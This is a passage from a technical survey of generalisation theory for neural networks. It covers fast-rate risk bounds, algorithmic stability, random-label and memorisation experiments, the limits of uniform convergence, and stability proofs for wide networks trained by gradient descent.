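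The square in the rate comes from bounding the excess risk by the squared gradient of the population risk F. If F is λ-strongly convex, the excess risk of h is at most ‖∇F(h)‖²/(2λ). At an empirical minimiser in the interior of the hypothesis set, the training gradient is zero, so the population gradient equals the gap between the population and training gradients. For a stable rule, this gap is of order √(v/n) + 1/n, up to logarithms, where v measures the noise in the gradients. Squaring it gives a bound of order v/n + 1/n². For β-smooth non-negative losses, v near the best hypothesis is at most about 2βF*, where F* is that hypothesis's population risk, so the first term is also of order 1/n² if F* is of order 1/n.

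The kitchen scale errs on two thirds of its readings, and its expected excess risk is exactly 1/(3n), so no proof could give it a rate of 1/n². If it erred on only one reading in n, the expected excess risk would be 1/(2n²). If F* is exactly zero and every loss is strongly convex, all the losses have the same unique minimiser, and a single example is enough to find it. The 1/n² rate therefore applies to a sequence of problems whose noise falls as the sample grows, rather than to one problem with more and more data.

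The published version, *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n^2)* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces strong convexity with the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires only that the excess risk is at most ‖∇F(h)‖²/(2λ). Losses that satisfy this condition need not be convex and can have many minimisers. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen found counterexamples to two of the paper's statements.

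ERM can be unstable under the PL condition, contrary to one lemma. In the counterexample, the minimisers form a curve, and replacing one example can move the ERM solution to a distant point on the curve. The gradient of the loss then changes by 2 − 1/n, whereas the lemma's upper bound is 100/n. The excess risk can still be of order 1/n², so the rate does not require the chosen minimiser to be stable.

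The excess-risk bound itself can also fail when the hypothesis set has a boundary. Suppose each example is a number j drawn from 1 to 2n. A hypothesis has one coordinate u in [0, 1] and a coordinate vⱼ in [−1, 1] for each number. Its loss on example j is 1 − u + (1 − vⱼ)²/4. The slope in u is −1 everywhere, even at the minimum, so the PL condition holds trivially. One version of ERM sets u = 1, with vⱼ = 1 for every number in the sample and vⱼ = −1 for all others. It has no training error, but its population risk is at least 1/2 because at least half of the numbers are unseen.

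Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also proved a replacement bound that does not use stability. It assumes smooth non-negative losses on an unrestricted space and the PL condition on the empirical risk. If the gradient noise at the best hypothesis is of order 1/n, every empirical minimiser has excess risk of order 1/n². The bound requires only 4β/λ examples, or 400 when β/λ = 100.

### Which conditions a neural network could meet

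The risk of an ordinary neural network is not strongly convex in the weights. A strongly convex risk has only one minimiser, but swapping two hidden units changes the network's weights without changing its function, so the best weights are usually not unique.

The Bernstein condition can also follow from curvature of the loss as a function of the predictions. Suppose a network predicts a label y with squared loss, all outputs and labels lie in [−1, 1], and the class contains the best possible predictor g. The difference in loss between a network h and g is (h − g)(h + g − 2y), whose square is at most 16(h − g)². The excess risk is the mean of (h − g)², so the Bernstein condition holds with θ = 1 and K = 16, regardless of how the loss depends on the weights or how noisy the labels are.

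Fast rates depend on the size of the class as well as the noise. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) review proofs that neural networks can achieve fast rates without strong convexity. For a target function with smoothness r (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) on d inputs, the squared error falls like n^(−2r/(2r+d)), up to logarithmic factors. This is faster than 1/√n only if 2r exceeds d. For r = 2 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the exponent is about 0.0013, so going from 1 example to 10,000 reduces the bound by about 1%.

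A network can do better if the target has a simpler structure. In Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, the probability of each class is a composition of functions that each depend smoothly on at most d* variables, or take a maximum. The labels satisfy the Tsybakov condition with exponent s. For r ≥ 1, the best possible rate has exponent

(s + 1)r / (d* + (s + 2)r),

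and deep networks trained with the hinge loss achieve it up to logarithmic factors. Excess risk here means the excess over the best classifier of any kind, so it includes the error from approximating that classifier with a network. For r = 2 and d* = 4:

| s | Exponent | Rate at n = 10,000, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
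| No near-ties (s = ∞) | 1 | 0.0001 |

The number of input pixels does not appear in the rate, which beats 1/√n whenever s·r exceeds d*. Zhang and colleagues argue that even s = ∞ is realistic for image classification, because most images clearly belong to one class. This is the most plausible of the fast-rate conditions for a network, but whether it holds depends on the task. For example, whether a borrower will repay a loan remains uncertain however much data the lender has, and many applicants may be close to the dividing line between the two classes.

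The choice of loss can also affect the rate. Zhang and colleagues note that low label noise generally does not speed up the convergence of the logistic risk, and that networks trained with the logistic loss, which is common in practice, may not reach the optimal rate.

These rates also assume that training finds an exact empirical minimiser in a class whose size the theory controls. Jiao and colleagues' guarantees cover the training algorithm, but only for projected gradient descent on a special architecture of parallel subnetworks. The theorem of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy does not restrict the size of the class and allows for optimisation error, but its bound depends on the stability parameter γ. For a network whose labels have hardly any near-ties, the theorem gives a rate close to 1/n only if replacing one training example changes the network's loss by an amount of order 1/n.

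## Whether stability can explain why neural networks generalise, 2016 to 2026

In the worst case, ordinary network training is nowhere near stable enough for a rate of 1/n. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on labels unrelated to the images (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016).

### Networks that fit random labels

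CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a class picked at random, which gives any predictor a true error of 0.9. They then trained standard networks with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels. Training took longer only by a small constant factor, and the networks made almost no mistakes on the training data. Without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), the generalisation gaps were:

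| Network | Parameters | Gap with true labels | Gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 0.49 | 0.89 |

On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and still fitted about 90% with explicit regularisation. The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when random noise replaced the images. They have ample capacity to do so, because a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to produce any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

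Uniform stability γ limits the expected gap under every distribution, including one with random labels, so these training procedures have γ of at least about 0.9. The same value applies when the labels are true, so a bound based on γ allows a gap of 0.9 for every network in the table and is no tighter for the one with a gap of 0.14 than for the one with 0.49.

A training procedure with γ = 0.1 would have a training error of at least 0.8 on random labels, so a procedure that fits them is not uniformly stable.

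*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the stronger point that an algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly has no useful uniform stability, because changing the label of one training image forces the retrained network to change its answer for that image.

Average stability avoids the problem because it depends on the distribution. For the Inception network it is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones. But average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so measuring it does not explain the gap. An explanation would have to derive its value from something else, such as the structure of the images or the course of training. Zhang and colleagues already remarked that this weaker notion of stability takes the data into account but is hard to use.

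Two papers from 2026 try to derive such a value from the training process. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* expresses the expected gap as an average of self-influences, the effect each training example has on the network's prediction for that same example, and relates these to gradients the optimiser already computes. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* tracks how sensitive the predictor is to a single example during training. It separates cases where low sensitivity guarantees a small gap from cases where stability provably cannot explain the result.

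### Norm-based bounds that grow with the sample

The random-label experiment is equally a problem for uniform convergence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that random labels would produce a high training error if training effectively searched only a simple class of functions. Researchers therefore turned to bounds that depend on the network that training returns. Several of these use the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values, in the hope that both stay small when the labels are true.

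Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how such bounds change with the sample size in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew like n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by 4.8. The bounds grew despite containing a factor of 1/√n because the weight norms in the numerator grew faster than √n.

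The bounds grew when SGD used one example per step. They behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. Nagarajan and Kolter still suspected a problem with uniform convergence itself, and constructed a linear classifier to demonstrate it.

Each input in their example has a short signal part, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and a long noise part with D random coordinates. One pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, with signs given by their labels. The learned weights therefore contain the signal, but also a trace of the noise in every training input. A positive score means a correct answer:

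| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

On a new input, the noise contribution has a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this is about 1, and the true error is about 0.00004. Yet the classifier gets every training input wrong once that input's noise is reversed.

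Let S be the training sample and S′ the same sample with all the noise reversed. The noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely to occur as S. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small set of samples, but it must hold for every classifier in the class on every other sample. If that set has a probability of 5%, then for at least 90% of samples S, neither S nor S′ is in it. The classifier trained on such an S has a true error near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm actually returns, all with tiny true errors.

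Stability does not involve S′. Removing a training input lowers its score from about 36 to about 4, but the input is still classified correctly, so the average stability is as small as the generalisation gap. Stability could therefore still explain generalisation, although calculating it here amounts to calculating the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter name algorithmic stability as a promising alternative.

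They found the same effect in a trained neural network. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them from between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample as likely as the original. The network misclassified every moved point. Its decision boundary runs between the spheres in most places, but bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere.

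The result applies to two-sided uniform convergence, which limits how far the empirical risk can be above or below the true error. It does not rule out one-sided bounds that limit only how far the true error can exceed the empirical risk, but standard techniques give two-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence can work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

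None of this contradicts the equivalence of uniform convergence and learnability in classification, because that theorem is about learning under every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

### Rare cases that a learner has to memorise

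Feldman argued that accuracy can require instability. In a data set of bird photographs, for example, a few combinations of species, pose and background are common, but many occur about once. If a learner cannot infer the label of a rare combination from the other combinations, it can either fit the label of the one example it has or ignore it.

Fitting an example's label helps a learner predict future examples of the same type. The benefit is meaningful if the type has a frequency of about 1/n, but almost zero if the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. A learner that has seen only one example of a type cannot tell which case applies, so it has to fit both kinds to be accurate.

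Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. Let τ be the expected frequency of a type that appears exactly once in the sample. Then, if the labels contain no noise,

excess error ≥ τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong),

where the excess is measured against the best possible learner. The proof follows the argument above: a learner that mislabels a one-off example also mislabels the whole type, whose expected frequency is τ.

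In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best learner has a true error of about 0.15. A learner that guesses the labels of one-off examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 0.07:

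| Learner | Training error | True error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Guesses on one-off examples | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The second learner is more stable and has half the gap, but it makes more mistakes on new data. Here 1/√n is 0.0045, and the best learner's gap is more than thirty times that, so no proof could show that its gap is of order 1/√n.

Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the trained network labels it correctly, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. Averaged over examples and samples, memorisation equals the expected gap, so it is average stability with an example deleted instead of replaced. Memorising a wrong label can also be necessary, if the example is the only one of its type in the sample and its label is still more likely to be right than any other. When a type has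 many examples, the mistake can be detected from the others, and memorising it can do harm.

The theory assumes that the rest of the data do not reveal the labels of rare types. A network that can infer these labels from related types has less need to memorise them. Not memorising also adds negligible error if few types have frequencies around 1/n.

Differentially private training prevents a network from memorising single labels, so its effect on accuracy is an indirect test of how much memorisation helps. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

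Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Retraining a network without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 ImageNet networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and absent from that of about 600. The difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups estimates how much the networks memorise it.

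About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Memorised examples are therefore only moderately more useful than others. On MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples, memorisation mattered much less.

The theory also predicts that single memorised images help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had a large effect. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. The pairs are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they involve a small share of the test set.

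*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the test to language tasks and found that removing the most memorised examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps because a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical data sets.

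### Learning well without being able to prove it

Even if a result looks stable on real data, it might not lead to a useful guarantee. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked when a bound can be tight, meaning close to the true error, for every distribution in which some hypothesis makes no mistakes.

Suppose a class can label d points in every possible way, and a sample contains at most d/2 of them. A learner that happens to favour the true labelling has an error of 0. A learner that picks at random among all labellings that fit the sample gets half of the unseen points wrong, so its error is about 1/4 or more. Both may return the same hypothesis on the same sample. A bound that uses only the sample and the hypothesis then gives the same value for both learners, and that value is wrong by at least 1/8 for one of them.

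Stability bounds also depend on the algorithm, so they would distinguish between these two learners. Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound of this kind. In one of their examples, an input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and its label is the remainder when a weighted sum of those numbers is divided by 11. Two different sets of weights give different labels to 10/11 of all inputs.

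With n < d examples, the sample cannot determine the weights, so the learner needs a bias, such as assuming that all weights after the first n are zero. If this assumption is true, the learner finds the right weights on about 90% of samples. If it is false, about 90% of samples still have a perfect fit that satisfies it, and on these the learner returns weights with an error of 10/11. The training error is 0 in both cases. For some weights, any estimate of the true error has a probability above 0.4 of being off by about 0.45 or more, while a coin flip between 0 and 10/11 would be wrong half the time.

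When its assumption is false, this learner is also unstable, because one new example usually changes its weights entirely. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that certain biases make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable have tight bounds. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) reports that the negative results cover biases towards nearly orthogonal functions. These results therefore do not depend on exact arithmetic with remainders.

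How much this matters for image or language models is debatable. Networks can represent the two-label version of the example, and some special architectures can learn part of it with SGD, but natural data may look nothing like the example. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems can be read in other ways. They advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks to state the distributions on which it is tight, or to make assumptions about the algorithm that exclude such biases.

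A developer can always get a tight estimate of the true error from held-out data, however unstable the training was. But this only measures the error after training and doesn't explain it.

### The disagreement in 2026

Sceptics think the results of 2016 and 2019 ended the attempt to explain trained networks with classical generalisation bounds. There is strong evidence against bounds that ignore the data, and against two-sided uniform convergence in the settings that Nagarajan and Kolter studied. The evidence against theory in general is weaker, and some sceptics have since become more hopeful about the study of very wide networks.

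In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a "learning mechanics" that resembles physics. It would describe how training proceeds, predict averages such as the test loss, and be tested by experiment. As evidence, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which width or depth becomes infinite, simple empirical laws such as the steady fall of loss with scale, regularities that recur across different networks, and methods for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones.

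This programme aims for accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees, so it gives up the kind of guarantee that uniform stability provides. A theory that predicted training and test loss for a given data set would also predict the gap between them, so average stability would follow from it. No such theory exists yet. Simon and colleagues call present understanding primitive, say that theory plays little role in everyday practice, and list the prediction of scaling laws among the open problems.

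In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider it unclear whether existing bounds explain why practical networks do not overfit, and cite evidence on both sides. Their main objection is that statistical theory leaves out something more basic, because a small gap between training and test error does not explain why the test error is small.

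In their example, an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, predicts that 0 goes to 0. A cubic formula modulo 19 fits the same three points and predicts 9. Each formula belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on the size of the class is the same for both. Stability does not distinguish them either, because a learner that always returns the first formula and a learner that always returns the second both have γ = 0. Among all functions that fit the data, as many send 0 to 9 as send it to 0.

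Some preference among functions must therefore come from outside the data. Past experience alone cannot supply it, because learning which preferences work is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. They measure length relative to the information the learner already has, and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

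No computer can carry out this procedure, and its guarantees can be looser than those of specialised methods. Critics object that any preference can count as simplicity in a suitably chosen programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this about simplicity in the abstract, so they tie program length to available information. The theory can explain real networks only if training approximates the ideal procedure, and they describe the evidence that it does as preliminary.

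## Stability bounds for trained networks, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several papers have proved that training can have small average stability when the labels follow a pattern, at least for simplified networks. Hardt and colleagues' bound is useless for non-convex losses and constant step sizes because it grows exponentially. Most of the new proofs avoid this growth by showing that the loss of a very wide network is almost convex in the region that training reaches.

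### Why width makes a network nearly convex

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m units. On input x the output is

Φ(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

Full-batch gradient descent adjusts the weights wⱼ, while each output weight uⱼ stays at +1/√m or −1/√m. The activation φ is smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid, and the loss is half the squared error. On one example with label y, the second derivatives of this loss form the matrix

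∇Φ∇Φᵀ + (Φ − y)·∇²Φ.

The term ∇Φ∇Φᵀ never adds downward curvature. The remaining term, which contains ∇²Φ, can add only a little. Each hidden unit contributes a term of size 1/√m to the output that depends only on that unit's weights, so ∇²Φ is at most of order 1/√m. Making the network a hundred times wider therefore reduces the bound on downward curvature by a factor of ten.

Two runs whose samples differ in one example are at most of order √(ηt) apart after t steps of size η. The error Φ − y at points between them can grow with that distance, so the downward curvature there is at most of order √(ηt/m). A step on the shared examples then multiplies the squared distance between the runs by at most about 1 + η√(ηt/m). Over t steps, the product of these factors stays bounded if m is at least of order (ηt)³, which is a million hidden units when ηt = 100. The proof that the training loss falls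 requires m to be at least of order (ηt)⁵, or ten billion hidden units for the same ηt.

Let r be the distance from the starting weights to the nearest weights that fit the training data perfectly. For T steps with ηT at most n, Richards and Kuzborskij bound the expected generalisation gap by order

(ηT/n) · (r²/(ηT)) = r²/n.

The bound does not depend on the length of training. A longer run gives the replaced example more time to influence the trained network, but the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the fit improves, so the example has less and less effect.

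The distance r distinguishes real labels from random ones. If the labels are coin flips, no network can have low population risk, so the bound implies that r² is at least of order n. If some fixed set of nearby weights can represent the pattern in the labels, r stays bounded as n grows.

A small generalization gap is useful only if training also fits the data closely. With ηT = nᵃ for some a between 0 and 1, the population risk is of order r²/nᵃ and the required width is n⁵ᵃ. For 10,000 examples, the 1/n rate requires a width of 10²⁰, and the 1/√n rate requires 10¹⁰.

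Label noise rules out the faster rate in this analysis. If the noise has variance σ², the training loss no longer shrinks towards zero during the useful part of the run, and the replaced example keeps increasing the distance between the two runs' weights. Ignoring constants, the bound on excess risk becomes σ²/n¹⁻ᵃ + r²/nᵃ, where r is now the distance to the weights with the lowest population risk. The two terms shrink at the same rate when a = 1/2, which gives a bound of 1/√n after √n steps of constant size.

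### The neural tangent kernel regime

Most results for deeper networks rely on a simpler picture of a wide network. If the weights move a total distance r and the movement is spread over m hidden units, each unit's weights move only about r/√m. With r = 1 and m = 10,000, that is 0.01. Many tiny movements can add up to a large change in the output, yet they leave the gradient of the output almost unchanged. The network then behaves like a linear model,

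Φ(W, x) ≈ Φ(W₀, x) + ⟨∇Φ(W₀, x), W − W₀⟩,

where W₀ is the random starting point. The features of an input are the entries of its gradient at W₀, and training only decides how to weight them.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot and colleagues in 2018, is the inner product of the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights, taken at two inputs. As Ji and Telgarsky (2019) explain in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, and gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network behaves much like gradient descent on a linear model with that fixed kernel. A convex loss of a linear model is convex in the weights, so the stability argument for convex losses also applies to the wide network, with a small correction.

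In this regime, theorists usually assume that the gradient features separate the two classes with a margin κ: some direction v of length 1 satisfies y⟨∇Φ(W₀, x), v⟩ ≥ κ for every training example with label y = ±1. Moving a distance r of about ln(T)/κ from W₀ along v makes every training output correct by at least ln T, so the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yΦ)), is at most 1/T. A gap of order r²/n then becomes 1/(κ²n), up to logarithmic factors.

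Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, proved this rate for shallow networks with a width of only order r⁴. They used the fact that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than its value. The downward curvature is therefore at most the training loss times a factor of order 1/√m, so it shrinks as the network fits the data.

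### Deep networks on separable data

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the argument to networks with k hidden layers and smooth activations. Depth makes the curvature harder to control. Within a distance r of the starting point, ∇²Φ can be of order r³ᵏ/√m, and keeping its effect small requires a width of order r^(6k+4). After about n steps, the test loss is of order

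e^(O(k))/(κ²n),

up to logarithms. The factor e^(O(k)) reflects how strongly the output of a deep network can react to its weights at the start.

The required width grows only as a power of ln n, but it depends heavily on the margin κ. For κ = 0.1 and k hidden layers, the factor 1/κ^(6k+4) is 10¹⁶ when k = 2 and 10⁶⁴ when k = 10. For noisy labels, Taheri and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n after √n steps, which requires a width of order n^(3k+3).

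Before simplification, Taheri and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps. On separable data the loss falls quickly enough that this sum stays bounded up to logarithms, which gives the 1/n rate. The sum is easy to compute, and they evaluated the bound on two-class problems from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, using networks with two hidden layers of 250 to 600 units. The values were close to the measured gaps. But they are not guarantees, because each came from a single training sample and nobody can check the width condition. Even with r = 1, the condition requires 6¹⁶ units per layer, about three trillion, times a constant that depends on depth.

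### Why class-size bounds can also reach 1/n

These proofs need smooth activations, but most networks use the ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Katende (2025, *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*) shows that no bound on how fast the gradient changes can hold everywhere for a ReLU network, even when training looks stable.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers deep ReLU networks by returning to the size of the function class. It measures size by Rademacher complexity, which is how strongly the best-matching function in the class correlates, on average, with random signs assigned to the sample points. For networks within a distance r of a good solution, this complexity is of order r/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

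The usual bound on the gap is proportional to this complexity, so it stays at 1/√n. Ji and Telgarsky's shallow networks have a guarantee of order 1/(κ²√n) for this reason. The usual bound treats a network with a training loss of zero no better than one with a large loss. For smooth losses such as the logistic, an inequality from Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari's 2010 work takes the training loss into account:

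gap ≲ √(training loss) · R + R²,

where R is the Rademacher complexity and the formula omits logarithms and smaller terms. When the training loss is near zero, only R² remains, which is of order r²/n. The 1/n rate therefore comes from data without noise, and a proof can reach it through either stability or class size.

The resulting bound for deep ReLU networks is of order k⁶/(κ²n), averaged over the steps of training. Earlier proofs tracked a disturbance through the network and multiplied by a constant at each layer, so their bounds grew exponentially in k. Li and colleagues instead controlled all layers on a fine grid of inputs and extended the result to the inputs in between. The grid has exponentially many points, but only the logarithm of their number enters the bound.

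Whether k⁶ is an improvement at realistic depths depends on the unstated constant in e^(O(k)). For example, eᵏ exceeds k⁶ only from 17 layers, while e²ᵏ exceeds it from five. With ten layers and κ = 0.1, k⁶/(κ²n) falls below 1 only when n exceeds 100 million examples. The width condition is also stricter than the paper's comparison with earlier work suggests. The comparison lists k¹⁶/κ⁸, which is enough for a low training error, but the theorem on test error requires an additional factor of n³d, where d is the number of input coordinates.

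### Larger steps in homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues avoid the NTK regime. In an H-homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴴ, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and normalising all but the last three layers gives H = 3.

A step of size ηₜ changes the direction of the weights as much as a step of size ηₜ‖wₜ‖ᴴ⁻² on the unit sphere would. The loss is max(0, −yΦ), which pushes the weights towards zero whenever a prediction is wrong. Because the labels are noisy, some predictions always stay wrong, and with suitable step sizes the norm ‖wₜ‖ falls at least as fast as 1/√t. For H = 3, a step of order 1/√t is then only of order 1/t on the sphere, so the older argument for non-convex losses applies there.

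The theorem bounds the gap by order T^q/n for some q below 1, but q can be very close to 1. In one of the paper's examples, where the loss on the sphere is between 1 and 2.83, q is at least 0.97. The bound is then at least 0.92 after one pass over 10,000 examples and useless after two. In principle the bound allows several passes, but in this example the number allowed grows no faster than about n^0.03.

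The proof also assumes that the training loss never falls below half of the lowest possible population risk, so it does not apply to networks that fit noisy training data perfectly.

### Networks that fit the data with the smallest weights

In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the network fits every label exactly. Their learning rule returns the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that achieve this fit. No practical algorithm is known to find these weights in general, but they are a common idealisation of the result of very long training.

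Two such solutions may have very different weights and still compute nearly the same function, so El Harzli and colleagues compare outputs instead of weights. They prove that the whole network is stable if its early layers form a stable sub-network and the next layer's weight matrix is nearly rank one.

A rank-one layer passes on a single number for each input. Because ReLU layers without biases preserve positive scaling, the remaining layers can only multiply positive numbers by one constant and negative numbers by another. The training labels fix both constants. The small-norm requirement keeps the number away from zero on training inputs, since later layers would need large weights to turn a tiny number into a label of ±1. Replacing a training example therefore has little effect on the output as long as the number stays nearly the same.

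The theorem can multiply the instability of the sub-network by a large factor. Suppose some network fits the data with a norm of at most 2 in every layer. For ten layers with the rank-one matrix in the fifth, the factor is about 524,000.

El Harzli and colleagues also give an example in which the sub-network is stable but the next layer has rank two. Replacing the training point (1/2, 0) with (1/4, 0) doubles the output at (1/2, 0) from 1 to 2. The example has only two training points and does not extend to large samples. A sample containing both versions of the point would need an output of 1 at each, which is impossible because doubling the input doubles the output.

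The main gap in the theory is that it assumes a stable sub-network exists. The theorem shows how stability passes through a network, but does not explain how that stability arises.

### How closely the assumptions match networks in use

The table omits constants and logarithms. As before, k is the number of hidden layers, κ is the margin, d is the number of input coordinates, and r is the distance from the starting weights to good weights.

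| Result | Network and training rule | Data assumption | Rate | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Shallow, smooth; gradient descent with ηT = nᵃ | Perfect fit at distance r | r²/nᵃ | n⁵ᵃ |
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Same, with ηT = √n | Noisy labels | 1/√n | n^2.5 |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Shallow; gradient descent | Near-perfect fit at distance r | r²/n | r⁴ |
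| Taheri and colleagues | Deep, smooth; gradient descent, about n steps | Separable with margin κ | e^(O(k))/(κ²n) | 1/κ^(6k+4) |
| Taheri and colleagues | Same, √n steps | Noisy labels | 1/√n | n^(3k+3) |
| Li and colleagues (class size) | Deep ReLU; gradient descent with ηT of order n | Separable with margin κ | k⁶/(κ²n) | n³k¹⁶d/κ⁸ |
| Ma and colleagues | Homogeneous; SGD, steps of order 1/√t if H = 3 | Noisy labels, training loss bounded below | T^q/n, q < 1 | No condition |
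| El Harzli and colleagues | Deep ReLU; exact minimum-norm fit | Stable sub-network, then a nearly rank-one layer | Same order as the sub-network | No condition |

The most obvious mismatch is width, since the theorem requires trillions of units per layer and real layers have hundreds or thousands. But the conditions may be largely artifacts of the proofs. Li and colleagues trained shallow ReLU networks with 128 hidden units on a small problem whose label depends on two of the d coordinates, and the test error was about 0.15·d²/n. Since 1/κ is of order d here, this matches the predicted 1/(κ²n) at a width far below what the theorem requires.

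A more serious limitation of the NTK regime is that its features are fixed, whereas a network in use can learn new ones. Taheri and colleagues demonstrate the difference on the XOR problem, where each input is a list of d signs and the label is the product of the first two. Training in the NTK regime needs order d² examples. A network with quadratic activations, trained with very large steps, needs only order d, up to logarithmic factors, and learns the task in about ln d steps. In their experiments, 20 hidden units and batches of 6d examples were enough. The theorem requires batches of d·(ln d)¹⁴, which is smaller than d² only when d exceeds about 10²⁴, so the experiments are better evidence at realistic sizes.

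*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that computing uniform stability is usually intractable for deep networks, because it involves a search over all neighbouring training sets and all test points.

The gradient-descent proofs for wide networks use steps small enough for the training loss to fall steadily. In practice, gradient descent often takes larger steps, and researchers who study these use "stable" in a different sense.

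### Minima where gradient descent can come to rest

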